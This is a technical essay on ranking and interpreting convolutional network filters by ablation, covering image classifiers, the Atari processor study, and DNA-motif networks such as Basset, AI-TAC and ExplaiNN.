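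Removing the two filters together tests whether they cancel each other out. If they do, the joint effect is near zero even though the individual effects are large. The excess used to find substitutes can't identify such a pair, because with signed drops it is 0 − 5 + 5 = 0, and it is also zero for two unrelated filters. Gradient × activation can narrow the search to pairs whose contributions have opposite signs and similar sizes across many images.

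One should dismiss the pair only if the two filters cancel on many images. If $a$ measures the brightness on the left of a patch and $b$ measures the brightness on the right, they cancel on a blank wall, but their difference detects the wall's edge.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found a similar case in a tiny, non-convolutional network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. They removed connections as well as units. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. Cutting a loop from one output unit back to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. But removing that whole unit, with all 11 of its connections including the loop, did almost no harm.

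The unit stood for "do nothing". One input raised its activation and the loop lowered it. With the loop removed, nothing offset the input and the player froze. Removing that input as well restored normal play. The penalty $\max(0, u - v)$ behaves the same way if $u$ is the input, $v$ is the loop and both equal 5. Removing $v$ raises the penalty from 0 to 5, while removing $u$, or both, leaves it at 0.

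The loop is the most influential connection, but it holds back a harmful input rather than helping with aiming or dodging. Shapley values also ranked it highly. Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that these values measure how much an element contributes without showing what it computes. Finding the mechanism required examining the activity of the units involved.

One could object that $a$ and $b$ are important under the definition in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which describes a method for splitting a network's weights into parts. The paper defines a part as causally unimportant on an input if one can remove any amount of it without changing the output, whether or not one also removes other unimportant parts. Removing either $a$ or $b$ alone changes the output, so both are important by this definition.

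The conclusion changes if the parts don't have to be single filters. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) develops the method further and applies it to a small language model, where the parts are patterns of weights that can span several units. In the example, the next layer multiplies the outputs (5, 5) by the weights (1, −1), which gives 5 − 5 = 0. Treated as one part, this pair of weights has no effect on the image's result and can be removed. The conclusion therefore depends partly on treating the filter as the unit of explanation, a choice that Hu and colleagues say should be a hypothesis.

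### Filters that everything depends on

A filter in an early layer may detect something so basic that nearly every later filter depends on it. Suppose a network with ten classes is right 90% of the time on each, and one first-layer filter detects contrast between light and dark. Without that filter, the network's accuracy falls to chance.

| Filter removed | Accuracy on cats | Average accuracy on the other nine classes | Fall on cats minus fall on the others |
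|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | |
| Contrast | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Whiskers | 40% | 90% | 50 points |

The contrast filter ranks first even when the ranking uses only cat pictures, with a fall of 80 points against 50. It doesn't explain how the network tells cats from other things, because removing it harms every class equally.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* uses a version of the test in the last column. It removes a growing share of a network's components, measures the area under the performance curve for the target class and for the other classes, and subtracts one area from the other. Checking several classes and the wrong answers helps because a badly damaged network may label every image a dog, which raises its accuracy on dogs to 100%.

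Ablating units can impair recognition selectively rather than generally. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle found units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words in networks trained without labels. Removing them caused separate, selective failures of recognition.

A filter with a general effect can still be worth inspecting. Detecting contrast is a step in recognising a cat, so a contrast filter is relevant to anyone who wants to know how the network processes images in general. A nearly constant filter is a worse candidate, although replacing its output with zero can do similar damage. Replacing the output with its mean distinguishes the two, because this barely changes the output of a nearly constant filter.

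### The Donkey Kong transistor

A specific effect can also mislead. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a device that engineers already understand completely. They used a simulation of the 3,510-transistor processor in an Atari game console and treated the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its behaviours.

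They disabled each transistor by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The 1,560 transistors that stopped every game are like the contrast filter. The 186 that stopped only one game belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that aren't specific to any game. A researcher who didn't know how processors work might find these transistors more informative and conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". Presumably one game's start-up code used a circuit in a way that the other two didn't, and a fourth game might use it as well.

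It is easy to make the same mistake with filters. If removing a filter damages only the zebra class, out of ten, the filter could be a zebra detector, or equally a stripe detector in a dataset where only zebras have stripes. Adding images of other striped things would distinguish the two. If removing the filter also damages the recognition of striped shirts and pedestrian crossings, the filter detects stripes. Jonas and Kording similarly suggest that disabling the processor's transistors would be far more meaningful if one could control exactly which code was running.

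The result may not fully apply to convolutional filters. People designed the processor, and forcing a transistor on isn't the same as removing it. The study also recorded only whether each game started, not how it played, whereas a filter's effects come in degrees and its preferred images provide further evidence. Still, the study shows that removing every part of a system in turn, with no sampling noise, can leave its workings unexplained. The experimenters could tell because they already knew how the processor worked.

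### Filters that change the confidence but not the answer

In the next example, a network gives each of ten cat photographs a score of 6 for cat and 3 for dog. One filter controls the scale of the scores. Removing it lowers them to 2 and 1 on every photograph, so cat still wins. Another filter detects whiskers, which are visible in only one photograph. Removing it lowers the cat score on that photograph from 6 to 2, so dog wins.

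| Average effect over the ten photographs | Scale filter removed | Whisker filter removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in cat score | 4 | 0.4 |
| Fall in cat score minus dog score | 2 | 0.4 |
| Rise in loss | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Correct answers lost | 0 | 1 |

The scale filter ranks first by class score, score difference and loss, but it never affects which class scores higher. It multiplies both classes' scores by the same factor, and subtracting one score from the other doesn't remove that factor.

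On a single photograph, the score difference ranks a filter whose removal changes the answer above one whose removal only shrinks the winning class's lead, because changing the answer requires removing the whole lead. Averaging over many photographs can misleadingly reverse this order, because small reductions on every photograph can add up to more than one reduction that changes the answer.

Counting changed answers as well as measuring the loss identifies most such filters. A more precise test multiplies all the altered network's scores by the single constant that brings them closest to the original scores. For the scale filter, a constant of 3 restores the original scores. For the whisker filter, no single constant helps, because nine photographs need no correction and the tenth has the classes in the wrong order.

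*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that GPT-2's scores can change with little effect on its answers when it completes a sentence with a person's name. The researchers removed features, which are learned patterns of activity across many neurons, starting with those most selective for particular names. Removing the first lowered the right name's average lead in score from 3.71 to 3.60 and the share of correct answers from 100% to 98.4%. Removing 14 more lowered the lead to 3.33 but did not reduce the share of correct answers any further. Each feature mattered mainly for its own name, so the removals did not simply scale down every lead. Removing a single feature lowered the lead by 0.67 on average for prompts whose answer was that feature's name, and hardly changed it for the rest.

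A component can also have a large, specific effect by acting on an answer that earlier layers have already found. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a model that fills in digits on a puzzle board. The researchers used 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit. The model was about to fill one of these cells, and they replaced the values of the last-layer neurons linked to that cell with their means. The score of the correct digit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 59 percentage points, while the score for the other cell rose by only 0.66.

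Those last-layer neurons would rank near the top of almost any list, and they pass the test of specificity. But the middle layers had already ranked the correct digit first. The last-layer neurons made the model commit to filling that cell at that point, so someone who inspected them to learn how the model solves puzzles would be looking too late in the network. One can check for this by testing whether the answer is already present in the layers before the filter. The check is imperfect because a layer can contain information that the model doesn't use.

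### Information that the network doesn't use

Rankings by selectivity or by probes can place a filter high even though the network ignores it, which rankings by ablation rarely do. Probes are simple classifiers trained to guess the class from the outputs of some filters. The argument for ranking filters in these ways is that if a filter's output predicts the class, the network must use that output to decide. The cat detector's ear filter D is a counterexample, because a probe that reads only D would be right every time even though the network doesn't use D.

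Jonas and Kording found a similar case in the processor, where a few transistors switched on and off at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. Neuroscientists often treat such tuning as evidence of what a cell does. But Jonas and Kording knew from the processor's design that none of the five transistors they displayed was directly involved in setting the brightness. They think the link probably came from differences between stages of the game.

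*Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) compared probes with ablation in four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. The comparison used 50 classes for AlexNet and eight for the others.

1. For each class and layer, they measured every unit's selectivity, which here means its average activation on the class minus its average on other classes. They also measured its magnitude, the average activation over all images.
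2. They divided the layer into four equal bands by selectivity and each band into four by magnitude, which gave 16 groups with the same number of units.
3. They trained a linear probe on each group to recognise the class.
4. They set the whole group to zero and counted how many places the right class fell in the network's ranking of classes. A fall from first to fourth counts as 3.

The probes did best on groups of units that respond either more or less to the class than to other images. Removing the units that respond less had no effect on recognition of the class. Most of the damage came from removing the one group that was both the most selective for the class and the most active. Removing that group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places, while "junco", a bird, never fell by more than 60 in any layer. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, other groups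 mattered too. Hayne and colleagues conclude that the units probes find only partly overlap with the influential ones.

The experiment is good evidence that a high probe score doesn't predict damage, but weaker evidence that the network ignores the units that respond less to the class. Hayne and colleagues averaged the damage only over images of the class in question, so they could hardly have detected the effect of those units. Suppose that a filter outputs 0 on cats and 0.8 on dogs, and that the cat score includes it with a weight of −5. Zeroing the filter changes nothing on cat pictures, where its output is already 0. On dog pictures, it raises the cat score by 4, and some dogs may be classified as cats. Measuring the effect on images where the filter is active would show whether the network uses it.

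Magnitude matters for a similar reason. Zeroing a large activation is a bigger change than zeroing a small one, so zeroing active groups would tend to do more damage even if the network relied on all the groups equally. This explains only part of the result, because zeroing groups that were active but not selective did much less damage in AlexNet and VGG-16.

Removing a filter may also have no effect because other filters carry the same information. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes easily interpreted units in a language model, such as one that separates grammatical words from content words. Removing a single one changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 on the scale of the loss. The paper attributes this to training having spread each feature over many units, and recommends removing the feature from all of them at once. In a convolutional layer, this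 would mean finding the direction in the layer's outputs that best separates cats from other images, and subtracting each output's component along it. If the cat score still doesn't change, but removing a direction known to be useful does change it, the network probably doesn't use the information at that point.

Changing a filter's value can give evidence that removing it doesn't. When both substitutes in $\max(a, b)$ output 1, copying in $a = 2$ from another image raises the result to 2. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) similarly argues that the two experiments measure different quantities, so a component can pass one and fail the other without any measurement error. A filter with a weight of zero, like D, fails both.

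### Shortcut filters

A surprising filter at the top of the list may be a true positive. Hohman and colleagues found that Inception recognises the tench partly by the hands holding the fish. If most of the training photographs show anglers with their catch, hands are a good clue and the network may really use them, though an inspector who expected scales or fins might suspect a fault in the score. A clue that works in the dataset but isn't part of the thing itself is called a shortcut.

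In a made-up version, the tench score is 3 × hands + 1 × scales, and the network outputs "tench" if the score is above 2.

| Photograph | Hands | Scales | Tench score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angler holding a tench | 1 | 1 | 4 | tench |
| Tench in a pond | 0 | 1 | 1 | not a tench |
| Hands holding a loaf of bread | 1 | 0 | 3 | tench |

On the anglers' photographs, removing the hands filter lowers the score by 3, and removing the scales filter lowers it by 1. The hands filter is correctly ranked first, because it provides most of the evidence and removing it changes the answer. Its surprising rank reflects the data, in which hands and tench nearly always appear together.

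The test is to find or make photographs that separate the clue from the class, like the other two in the table. If the network misses the fish in the pond and labels the loaf a fish, the hands filter's score was right. If it does neither, the filter may be doing something else, and its description should be rechecked. The same caution applies to filters in DNA networks that respond to repetitive stretches of letters.

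A shortcut also limits what researchers can learn about a subject from the network. Hu and colleagues note that a model may use computations unlike the process that produced its training data, so a mechanism found in the model is at most a hypothesis about the world. The hands filter explains how the network finds tench, but it isn't evidence about the fish's anatomy.

### When the effect is what matters

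The objections above may not matter to the many people who rank filters for reasons other than learning how the network computes its answer. For example, ablating a filter directly shows what would happen if it failed because of a hardware fault or a deliberate attack. In $a - b + c$, losing $a$ changes the output from 1 to −4, even though $a$ and $b$ normally cancel. The contrast filter is the first one to protect because every class depends on it.

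The scale filter never changes which animal the network names, but its effect on confidence can still matter. Suppose a program sends a photograph to a person for checking whenever the probability of the network's answer is below 90%. With the filter, that probability is 95% for the ten cat photographs, so the person checks none of them. Without it, the probability is 73%, and the person has to check all ten.

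The effect on the output is also the right measure for finding which single filter's removal would change a particular decision. If the network answers "yes" whenever $a - b + c$ is above zero, removing $a$ or $c$ reverses the answer, but removing $b$ doesn't. Ranking the filters by the size of their effects would have put $a$ and $b$ first.

The reply holds for pruning only if one deletes a single filter. A method that repeatedly deletes the filter with the smallest effect would start with $c$, the only one that carries the answer, and keep $a$ and $b$, which it could have deleted together without loss. Filter D adds nothing to the cat detector, but its unused information would help someone who wanted to reuse the network's feature maps in a new program that finds pointed ears.

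## Tests against known answers: filters that read DNA

It is hard to check whether the top-ranked filters in a photograph classifier belong there, because there is no independent list of the patterns it should detect. With networks that read DNA, researchers can check in two ways. They can convert a first-layer filter to the format biologists use to catalogue known motifs, then look for a match in the catalogue. They can also generate artificial DNA, plant chosen motifs in it and train a network to find them, so they know in advance which motifs the filters should detect.

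### Turning a filter into a motif

A DNA network receives each letter as four numbers, one for each of A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. A filter that covers 19 letters therefore has 19 × 4 = 76 weights. At each position along the sequence, it adds up the 19 weights that match the letters it covers.

A catalogued motif also has four numbers per position, but they are proportions, such as 90% T and 10% C. *Basset* describes a method for converting a filter's weights into proportions.

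1. Run the test sequences through the first layer and note the filter's highest output.
2. Collect every 19-letter stretch on which the output is more than half of that maximum.
3. Line up the stretches and count how often each letter occurs at each position.
4. Divide the counts by the number of stretches. The result is the filter's motif.
5. Search the catalogue for similar motifs with TomTom, a program that estimates how likely a similarity is to arise by chance.

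Information content measures how specific a motif is. If all four letters are equally common in the background, and $p_i(n)$ is the proportion of letter $n$ at position $i$, it equals

$$IC = \sum_i \Big(2 + \sum_n p_i(n)\log_2 p_i(n)\Big)$$

A position that is always T adds 2 bits, a position that is C or G equally often adds 1, and a position with no preference adds 0. For example, AP-1, a group of proteins that helps open DNA, binds the motif TGASTCA, where S stands for C or G. This motif has 13 bits, so it occurs by chance about once in 2^13 = 8,192 positions. A filter with a mild preference for A and T, which make up 75% of the letters at each of its 19 positions, has 3.6 bits and responds far more often.

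The cutoff in step 2 is arbitrary. *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks* (Koo and Eddy, 2019) uses 70% of the filter's maximum possible output and takes only the best stretch from each sequence. A lower cutoff admits weaker sites, which blurs the motif and can keep it from matching the known one. The motif describes only what the filter responds to, so one still needs an influence score to find out whether later layers use the filter's output.

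### Basset's influential filters without a match

In *Basset*, 45% of the 300 filters matched a catalogued motif at a threshold meant to keep false matches to about 10%. A filter's influence here is the sum of the squared changes in the 164 cell-type predictions when its output is replaced with its mean.

Some results agreed well with known biology. CTCF, a protein that helps to organise DNA in the nucleus, was the most predictive of accessibility across all cell types, and 12 filters covered parts or variants of its 19-letter site. AP-1, represented by four filters, was also highly influential. Filters that matched three known regulators of epithelial cells mattered most in those cells.

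But the filters at the top of the list often had no match. Basset's developer has remarked that unmatched filters with low-complexity patterns tend to rise to the top when filters are ranked by how much their output varies, a measure that correlates strongly with influence. Some of these filters respond to stretches of A and T, others to a C followed by a G, and others to scattered Cs and Gs.

The score may overrate such filters because it favours broad effects over specific ones. A filter that changes the prediction by 0.01 in each of the 164 cell types scores 164 × 0.01² = 0.0164, while a filter that changes it by 0.1 in a single cell type scores 0.01. A filter for general composition could therefore outrank one that identifies a particular kind of cell.

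Alternatively, the score may be right and the catalogue may be the wrong test of it. The catalogue lists the binding sites of proteins, so a filter that detects the overall share of Gs and Cs can't match anything in it, however much that share affects accessibility. Biologists already knew that accessible sites bound by proteins tend to be rich in G and C.

Experiments on the AP-1 motif support the second reading. Among test sequences with this motif near the centre, the network still distinguished accessible from inaccessible ones, with an AUC of 0.86. The AUC is the chance that the network scores a random accessible sequence above a random inaccessible one. A network that had learned only the motif would have had to guess, which gives an AUC of 0.5. The researchers also inserted the motif into random sequences and found that the roughly 100 letters around it affected the prediction. Stretches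 of A and T lowered it most clearly.

The insertions are good evidence that Basset uses composition, but weaker evidence about individual filters, because the researchers changed the DNA and not the filters. Removing the filter for A and T and repeating the insertions would show whether the effect depends on that filter.

### A different output and a different ranking

Four years later, simple filters ranked low in a similar network. Maslova, Ramirez and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning of immune cell differentiation*, trained AI-TAC to predict how accessible a 251-letter stretch of mouse DNA is in each of 81 types of immune cell. Like Basset, it has 300 first-layer filters of 19 letters. The researchers also replaced each filter's output with its mean, but they measured the effect differently, as Maslova (2020), in *Understanding gene regulatory mechanisms of mouse immune cells*, explains:

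$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_i - r_i^{(-j)}\big)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the correlation, across the 81 cell types, between the predicted and measured accessibility of sequence $i$, and $r_i^{(-j)}$ is the same correlation without filter $j$.

A correlation doesn't change if every prediction rises or falls by the same amount. Suppose the measured and predicted values for one sequence in three cell types are both 3, 4 and 5. One filter detects composition, and removing it lowers all three predictions by 1. Another detects a motif that matters only in the third cell type, and removing it lowers only that prediction by 1.

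| Filter removed | Predictions | Sum of squared changes (Basset) | Squared change in correlation (AI-TAC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | 2, 3, 4 | **3** | 0 |
| Motif | 3, 4, 4 | 1 | **0.018** |

This probably explains much of the difference between the two networks. Each score is correct for its own network's output, but Basset's includes whether a site is open at all, while AI-TAC's includes only how the site's accessibility varies between cell types. The researchers also trained AI-TAC on this correlation and calculated influence only on sequences it predicted well, which tend to be those whose accessibility varies most.

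One of Maslova's control experiments fits this explanation. Maslova trained a network on sequences with shuffled letters, which keeps the composition but destroys the motifs. The network's average correlation with the measurements was close to zero, but slightly higher than in two other controls. Maslova attributes this difference to the share of Gs and Cs, so composition seems to have a small real effect even on AI-TAC's output.

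### Motifs that return after retraining

A filter that matches no known motif could still be a new discovery, so Maslova and colleagues trained ten more networks, each on a different 90% of the data, and counted how many learned a similar motif. They used retraining to decide whether a pattern was real, while Grapotte and colleagues used it to set a minimum effect size.

| AI-TAC filters | Number | Matched a catalogued motif |
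|---|---|---|
| Motif recurred in at least 8 of the 10 networks | 99 | 76 (77%) |
| Motif recurred in fewer | 201 | 25 (12%) |

Part of this agreement comes from the method, because both comparisons used TomTom, and a vague motif is hard to match with anything, whether in a catalogue or in another network. The influence scores are more independent evidence because they don't involve TomTom, and they were also higher for filters that matched a known motif. One influential filter, number 9, had a long, complex motif with no match, and it may detect a binding site that nobody has catalogued.

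Even the number of matches is uncertain. The paper reports 101 matched filters, but one experiment in Maslova's thesis uses 61 at the same stated threshold.

To check whether the top filters were enough, Maslova kept only the 98 most influential ones and retrained the later layers. Accuracy returned almost to its original level, while random sets of similar size did considerably worse. Ranking by influence therefore identified filters that carry most of the useful information. Because of the retraining, the result doesn't show that the original network could have worked with those filters alone. Choosing filters by recurrence or by catalogue matches worked about as well, because all three methods selected much the same filters.

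Experiments in cells are a better test of the filters than the catalogue, because they record where a protein actually binds. Three of AI-TAC's filters matched Pax5, a protein that B cells need. Between 62% and 83% of the stretches of DNA that these filters influenced contained a real Pax5 binding site, depending on the filter and the stage of B cell. But stretches influenced by a filter for another protein, Ebf1, also contained many Pax5 sites, since the two proteins work together. The overlap confirms that the filters find the right regions, but it doesn't fully establish which protein each one detects.

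A motif's influence is spread across similar filters. DNA has two strands, and the same site has a different sequence on each, so a network may need one filter for each strand's version. AI-TAC learned ten such pairs. Maslova removed filters two at a time, choosing from the 40 most important, and found that the joint influence of similar filters was usually greater than the sum of their separate scores. Maslova concludes that redundancy between the filters makes the separate scores too low.

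This is plausible, but the formula squares each effect, which raises joint scores even without redundancy. Suppose removing either of two filters lowers the correlation by 0.1 on the same sequences, and removing both lowers it by 0.2. Each filter scores 0.01, but the pair scores 0.04, twice the sum of their separate scores. Similar filters tend to affect the same sequences, so one would need to repeat the test with unsquared drops to check for redundancy.

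The largest study of recurrence shows that a single network can miss motifs that many others learn. Wesolowska-Andersen, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning models predict regulatory variants in pancreatic islets*, trained 1,000 networks on DNA from the part of the pancreas that makes insulin. The training data included binding sites for six proteins, and the networks learned the motifs of all six. The motif for FOXA1 appeared in 838 networks, the one for CTCF in 833, and the one for HNF1A, the tenth most common, in only 418. The other 582 networks had no recognisable filter for HNF1A, so it couldn't appear in their top tens.

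On average, only 29 of the 320 filters in each network matched a known motif, but 177 were "informative". Wesolowska-Andersen and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks may have found new motifs. However, they counted a filter as informative if its output varied at all, so the unused ear filter in the cat detector would also count. About 143 filters always gave the same output, but this doesn't establish how many of the other 177 affected the predictions. An unmatched filter may also detect only part of a known motif.

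### Planted motifs

Koo and Eddy tested this last possibility on DNA in which they had planted motifs. They generated 25,000 random sequences of 200 letters and inserted one to five motifs into each, chosen from the motifs of 12 proteins. A network had to identify which proteins' motifs each sequence contained. Its first layer had 30 filters, each 19 letters wide, enough to cover a whole motif.

They mainly varied max pooling, a step after the first layer that divides each feature map into windows and keeps only the largest value in each. They adjusted the pooling after the second layer to keep the overall reduction the same. The table gives averages over five networks for each setting, except for the AUC, which is averaged over the 12 proteins.

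| Pooling window (letters) | AUC | Filters matching any catalogued motif | Filters matching a planted motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.966 | 24% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 45% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 99% | 97% |
| 25 | **0.973** | 99% | **98%** |
| 100 | 0.958 | 89% | 88% |

The networks with pooling windows of 2 and 25 solved the task about equally well, but nearly every filter in the network with the window of 25 held a planted motif, while almost no filter in the other network did.

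Koo and Eddy explain this with two filters that detect CAC and GTG. With a small window, the second layer receives fairly exact positions for both pieces, so it can distinguish CACGTG from GTGCAC, and both from CACNNNGTG, where N is any letter. With a window of 20, the second layer can detect only that both pieces are nearby, so it can't distinguish the three patterns. The first layer then has to learn whole motifs, because no later layer can assemble them.

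Two further experiments support this explanation. In networks without pooling after the first layer, only 0.7% of first-layer filters matched a planted motif, but 85% of second-layer filters did. When Koo and Eddy kept the window at 2 but narrowed the second-layer filters to a single position, so that they couldn't combine neighbouring pieces, the share of first-layer filters that matched a planted motif rose from 0.7% to 75%.

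The same thing happened with real DNA. With a window of 2, 11% of filters matched the motif of one of the 12 proteins, compared with 75% for a window of 25. The smaller window gave a slightly better AUC (0.911 against 0.903), perhaps because real binding sites vary more and a network can build more patterns from pieces.

The results also cast doubt on using the catalogue to judge filters. With a window of 4, about 14 of the 30 filters matched some catalogued motif, but only about 4 matched one that was in the data. The other ten or so would have seemed to reveal proteins that were in fact irrelevant to the task. Basset also uses a small window, and many of its unmatched filters covered parts of known motifs. Its figure of 45% could therefore include false matches and leave out filters that learned parts of real motifs.

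### What split motifs do to a ranking

Koo and Eddy didn't calculate influence scores, but their example with CAC and GTG is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose each sequence contains one of the three patterns, all equally common, and the network's score is 1 if it recognises the pattern and 0 if it doesn't.

| First layer | Patterns lost when one filter is removed | Influence of each filter |
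|---|---|---|
| Three filters, one for each whole pattern | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Two filters, CAC and GTG | 3 of 3 | 1 |

The pieces score three times as high as the whole patterns, although both networks do the same job. The scores are accurate, since the second network can't recognise anything without CAC. But CAC alone isn't the binding site of any protein in the example, so the most influential filter would have no correct match. Some of the unmatched filters at the top of a DNA ranking may detect pieces that many motifs share.

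A motif split across several filters also takes up more places on the list. If two filters each detect half of a motif, both are needed, so each gets full credit for it. Filters that each detect the whole motif can replace one another, so each may score near zero. Basset's 12 CTCF filters cover overlapping parts and variants of the site, so their scores could be too high or too low, and the rank of any one filter is a poor guide to the importance of CTCF.

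Counting the filters for each motif doesn't solve this, because the number varied even though the 12 proteins in the artificial data were equally common. Koo and Eddy think some motifs are harder to find from a random start. It is better to group the filters that match parts or copies of one motif and remove them together.

### A network with readable contributions

Another solution is to design the network so that filters can't combine. Novakovsky, Fornes and colleagues (2023), in *ExplaiNN*, gave each filter its own small network, called a unit, which turns the filter's feature map into a single number. The final layer only multiplies these numbers by weights and adds them:

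$$\text{score}_c(x) = b_c + \sum_j w_{jc}\,u_j(x)$$

Here $u_j(x)$ is the output of unit $j$ for sequence $x$, $w_{jc}$ is its weight for output $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. The unit's contribution is $w_{jc}\,u_j(x)$. Setting the unit's output to zero changes the score by exactly this amount, regardless of which other units are present, so single removal and Shapley values agree.

A unit's weight alone can mislead. Several units with CTCF motifs had negative weights for predicting CTCF binding, which would suggest that the motif is evidence against binding. But their contributions were negligible, so they barely affected the network's predictions.

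Novakovsky and colleagues trained a separate network of 100 units for each of 163 proteins, using experimental data on where the protein binds. They converted each unit's filter into a motif and measured how well that motif alone identified the binding sites. For 139 proteins (85.3%), the best motif came from one of the ten most important units. If importance were unrelated to motif quality, this would have happened for about 16 proteins.

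This is strong evidence that a top-ten list can contain the right answer. But the list missed the best motif for 24 proteins, although the second-best may have been nearly as good. The task also suited the method, because each network had only one protein to predict, whose own motif was likely to matter most.

A related test used proteins that are hard to tell apart by their motifs. The researchers replaced each filter with a network already trained to recognise one protein's binding sites, and applied the combined model to AI-TAC's data. The Pax5 network was important in B cells, while the networks for its relatives Pax3 and Pax7 contributed almost nothing. This matches the proteins' known roles, since Pax5 establishes B cells and the other two regulate muscle.

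How much accuracy the design loses depends on the task. On AI-TAC's data, ExplaiNN's average correlation was only 1–2% lower than AI-TAC's. On fruit fly DNA, its correlation with measured activity was 0.61 for one class of sequences and 0.71 for another, compared with 0.68 and 0.74 for an ordinary convolutional network. ExplaiNN couldn't learn how two different motifs affect each other at close range, and it failed to learn some motifs. When trained on 50 proteins with 33 types of motif between them, it recovered 19 types with 100 units and 21 with 300.

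### How closely influence followed the known answer

Influence matched the known answer best in ExplaiNN, where each filter works separately and its contribution is added to the score. In an ordinary network with large pooling windows, most filters should detect whole motifs, so a high-ranking filter is likely to have a recognisable meaning, although several filters that detect the same motif can still split or hide its influence. With small windows, as in Basset, a high-scoring filter may detect a whole motif, a piece shared between motifs, or general sequence composition, and the catalogue can confirm only the first.

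Some evidence suggests that removing filters also works in more complex networks. Novakovsky and colleagues removed seven filters for the FOX family of proteins, one at a time, from DanQ, a network that combines convolution with a component for longer-range patterns. The effects agreed with the contributions of the corresponding unit in ExplaiNN. This comparison covers only one family of motifs, so we can't infer much from it about how often the two methods would agree.

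More recent work still relies partly on the catalogue. Dey (2026), in *WTKO-CNN*, trained networks to distinguish DNA that is accessible only in normal mouse cells from DNA that is accessible only in cells without a particular protein. The missing protein provides a partial known answer, because its motif should help separate the two groups. One of the three datasets came from cells without Ebf1, and the motifs Dey extracted included Ebf1-like ones. But the method starts from the letters with the largest gradients and then compares the extracted motifs with known ones, so it tests the motifs more than it tests a ranking of filters. *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution* describes a successor to AI-TAC that predicts accessibility at each letter as well as in total. With such a network, one could measure whether removing a filter changes the prediction at the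 motif itself, which would help distinguish the effects of binding sites from those of composition.

Planted motifs would test influence more strictly if they differed in importance. For example, one could make some motifs raise the correct output by 1 and others by 3, add stretches of A and T that have no effect, and train some networks with a window of 2 and others with a window of 25. If influence works, the motifs worth 3 should rank above those worth 1, and the stretches of A and T should rank last. The CAC and GTG example suggests that this order is more likely to appear with the larger window, and that with the smaller one it may appear only after grouping the filters that make up each motif.

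## Inspecting the ten filters and testing what one concludes

After ranking the filters, the inspector has to turn ten scores into claims about what the filters do. People readily see patterns in a set of images, and a high score gives them a reason to look for them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that claims about networks should be hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. The inspector can meet this standard by writing down predictions before testing them and examining some filters without knowing their rank.

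### From images and weights to a prediction

Many inspections cover only the images that activate a filter most strongly. Suppose that for one filter these all show red sports cars, while the images that activate it moderately show red barns and red tulips, and the images that don't activate it at all include blue sports cars. The filter then detects red, but someone who saw only the strongest images couldn't tell whether it detected red or sports cars.

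1. View images at several levels of activation, for example the nine strongest, nine from around each of the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles, and nine on which the filter outputs zero. Mark the part of each image that activates the filter.
2. Read the incoming weights to see which earlier filters excite or inhibit this one, and at which positions.
3. Read the outgoing weights to see which later filters or classes it raises or lowers.
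4. Write down what the filter detects and what should happen without it, including which classes should suffer.
5. Test both statements on images that played no part in the ranking or the description.

A large weight doesn't always mean a large contribution. A weight of 2 on a feature map that averages 0.1 adds 0.2, while a weight of 0.5 on a map that averages 3 adds 1.5. So it is better to compare weights after multiplying each one by its map's typical activation.

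Researchers have explained a car filter in Inception by its connections to earlier filters for windows, wheels and car bodies. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, point out that such an explanation leaves out all the other connections into the filter. It also does not show how much of the filter's response the three connections account for.

For a filter that seems to detect whiskers, the written predictions might look like this.

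| Test | If it detects whiskers | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Paint the whiskers out of cat photographs | Activation falls to near zero | Activation stays high |
| Show seals, which also have whiskers | The filter responds | The filter doesn't respond |
| Remove the filter | The cat score falls only where whiskers are visible | The cat score falls just as much where they are hidden |

*LINE* (2026), a method that uses a language model to describe units, includes a test like the one in the top row. The test uses an image-editing model to remove the described object from photographs, then checks the unit's activation. In a 50-layer ResNet, removing volcanoes brought one unit's activation to near zero, and removing steam trains did the same for another. Editing out a volcano may also change the sky around it, so a useful control is to edit out something else of similar size.

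Drawn images give more control than edited photographs. Hamblin and colleagues studied an AlexNet filter that seemed to detect concentric circles. They drew arcs of many sizes and angles, which mostly raised the filter's activation. They then drew right-angled corners, which lowered it, so the filter was not responding to just any bent line.

These tests cover only what activates the filter. *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models* (2023) also tests how a unit affects the output. For one unit, the automatic description was "a dip or spread made from mashed avocado", and removing the unit cut accuracy on the guacamole class by 84%. An inspection needs both kinds of test, as the unused ear filter in the cat detector showed.

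### How well people understand single filters

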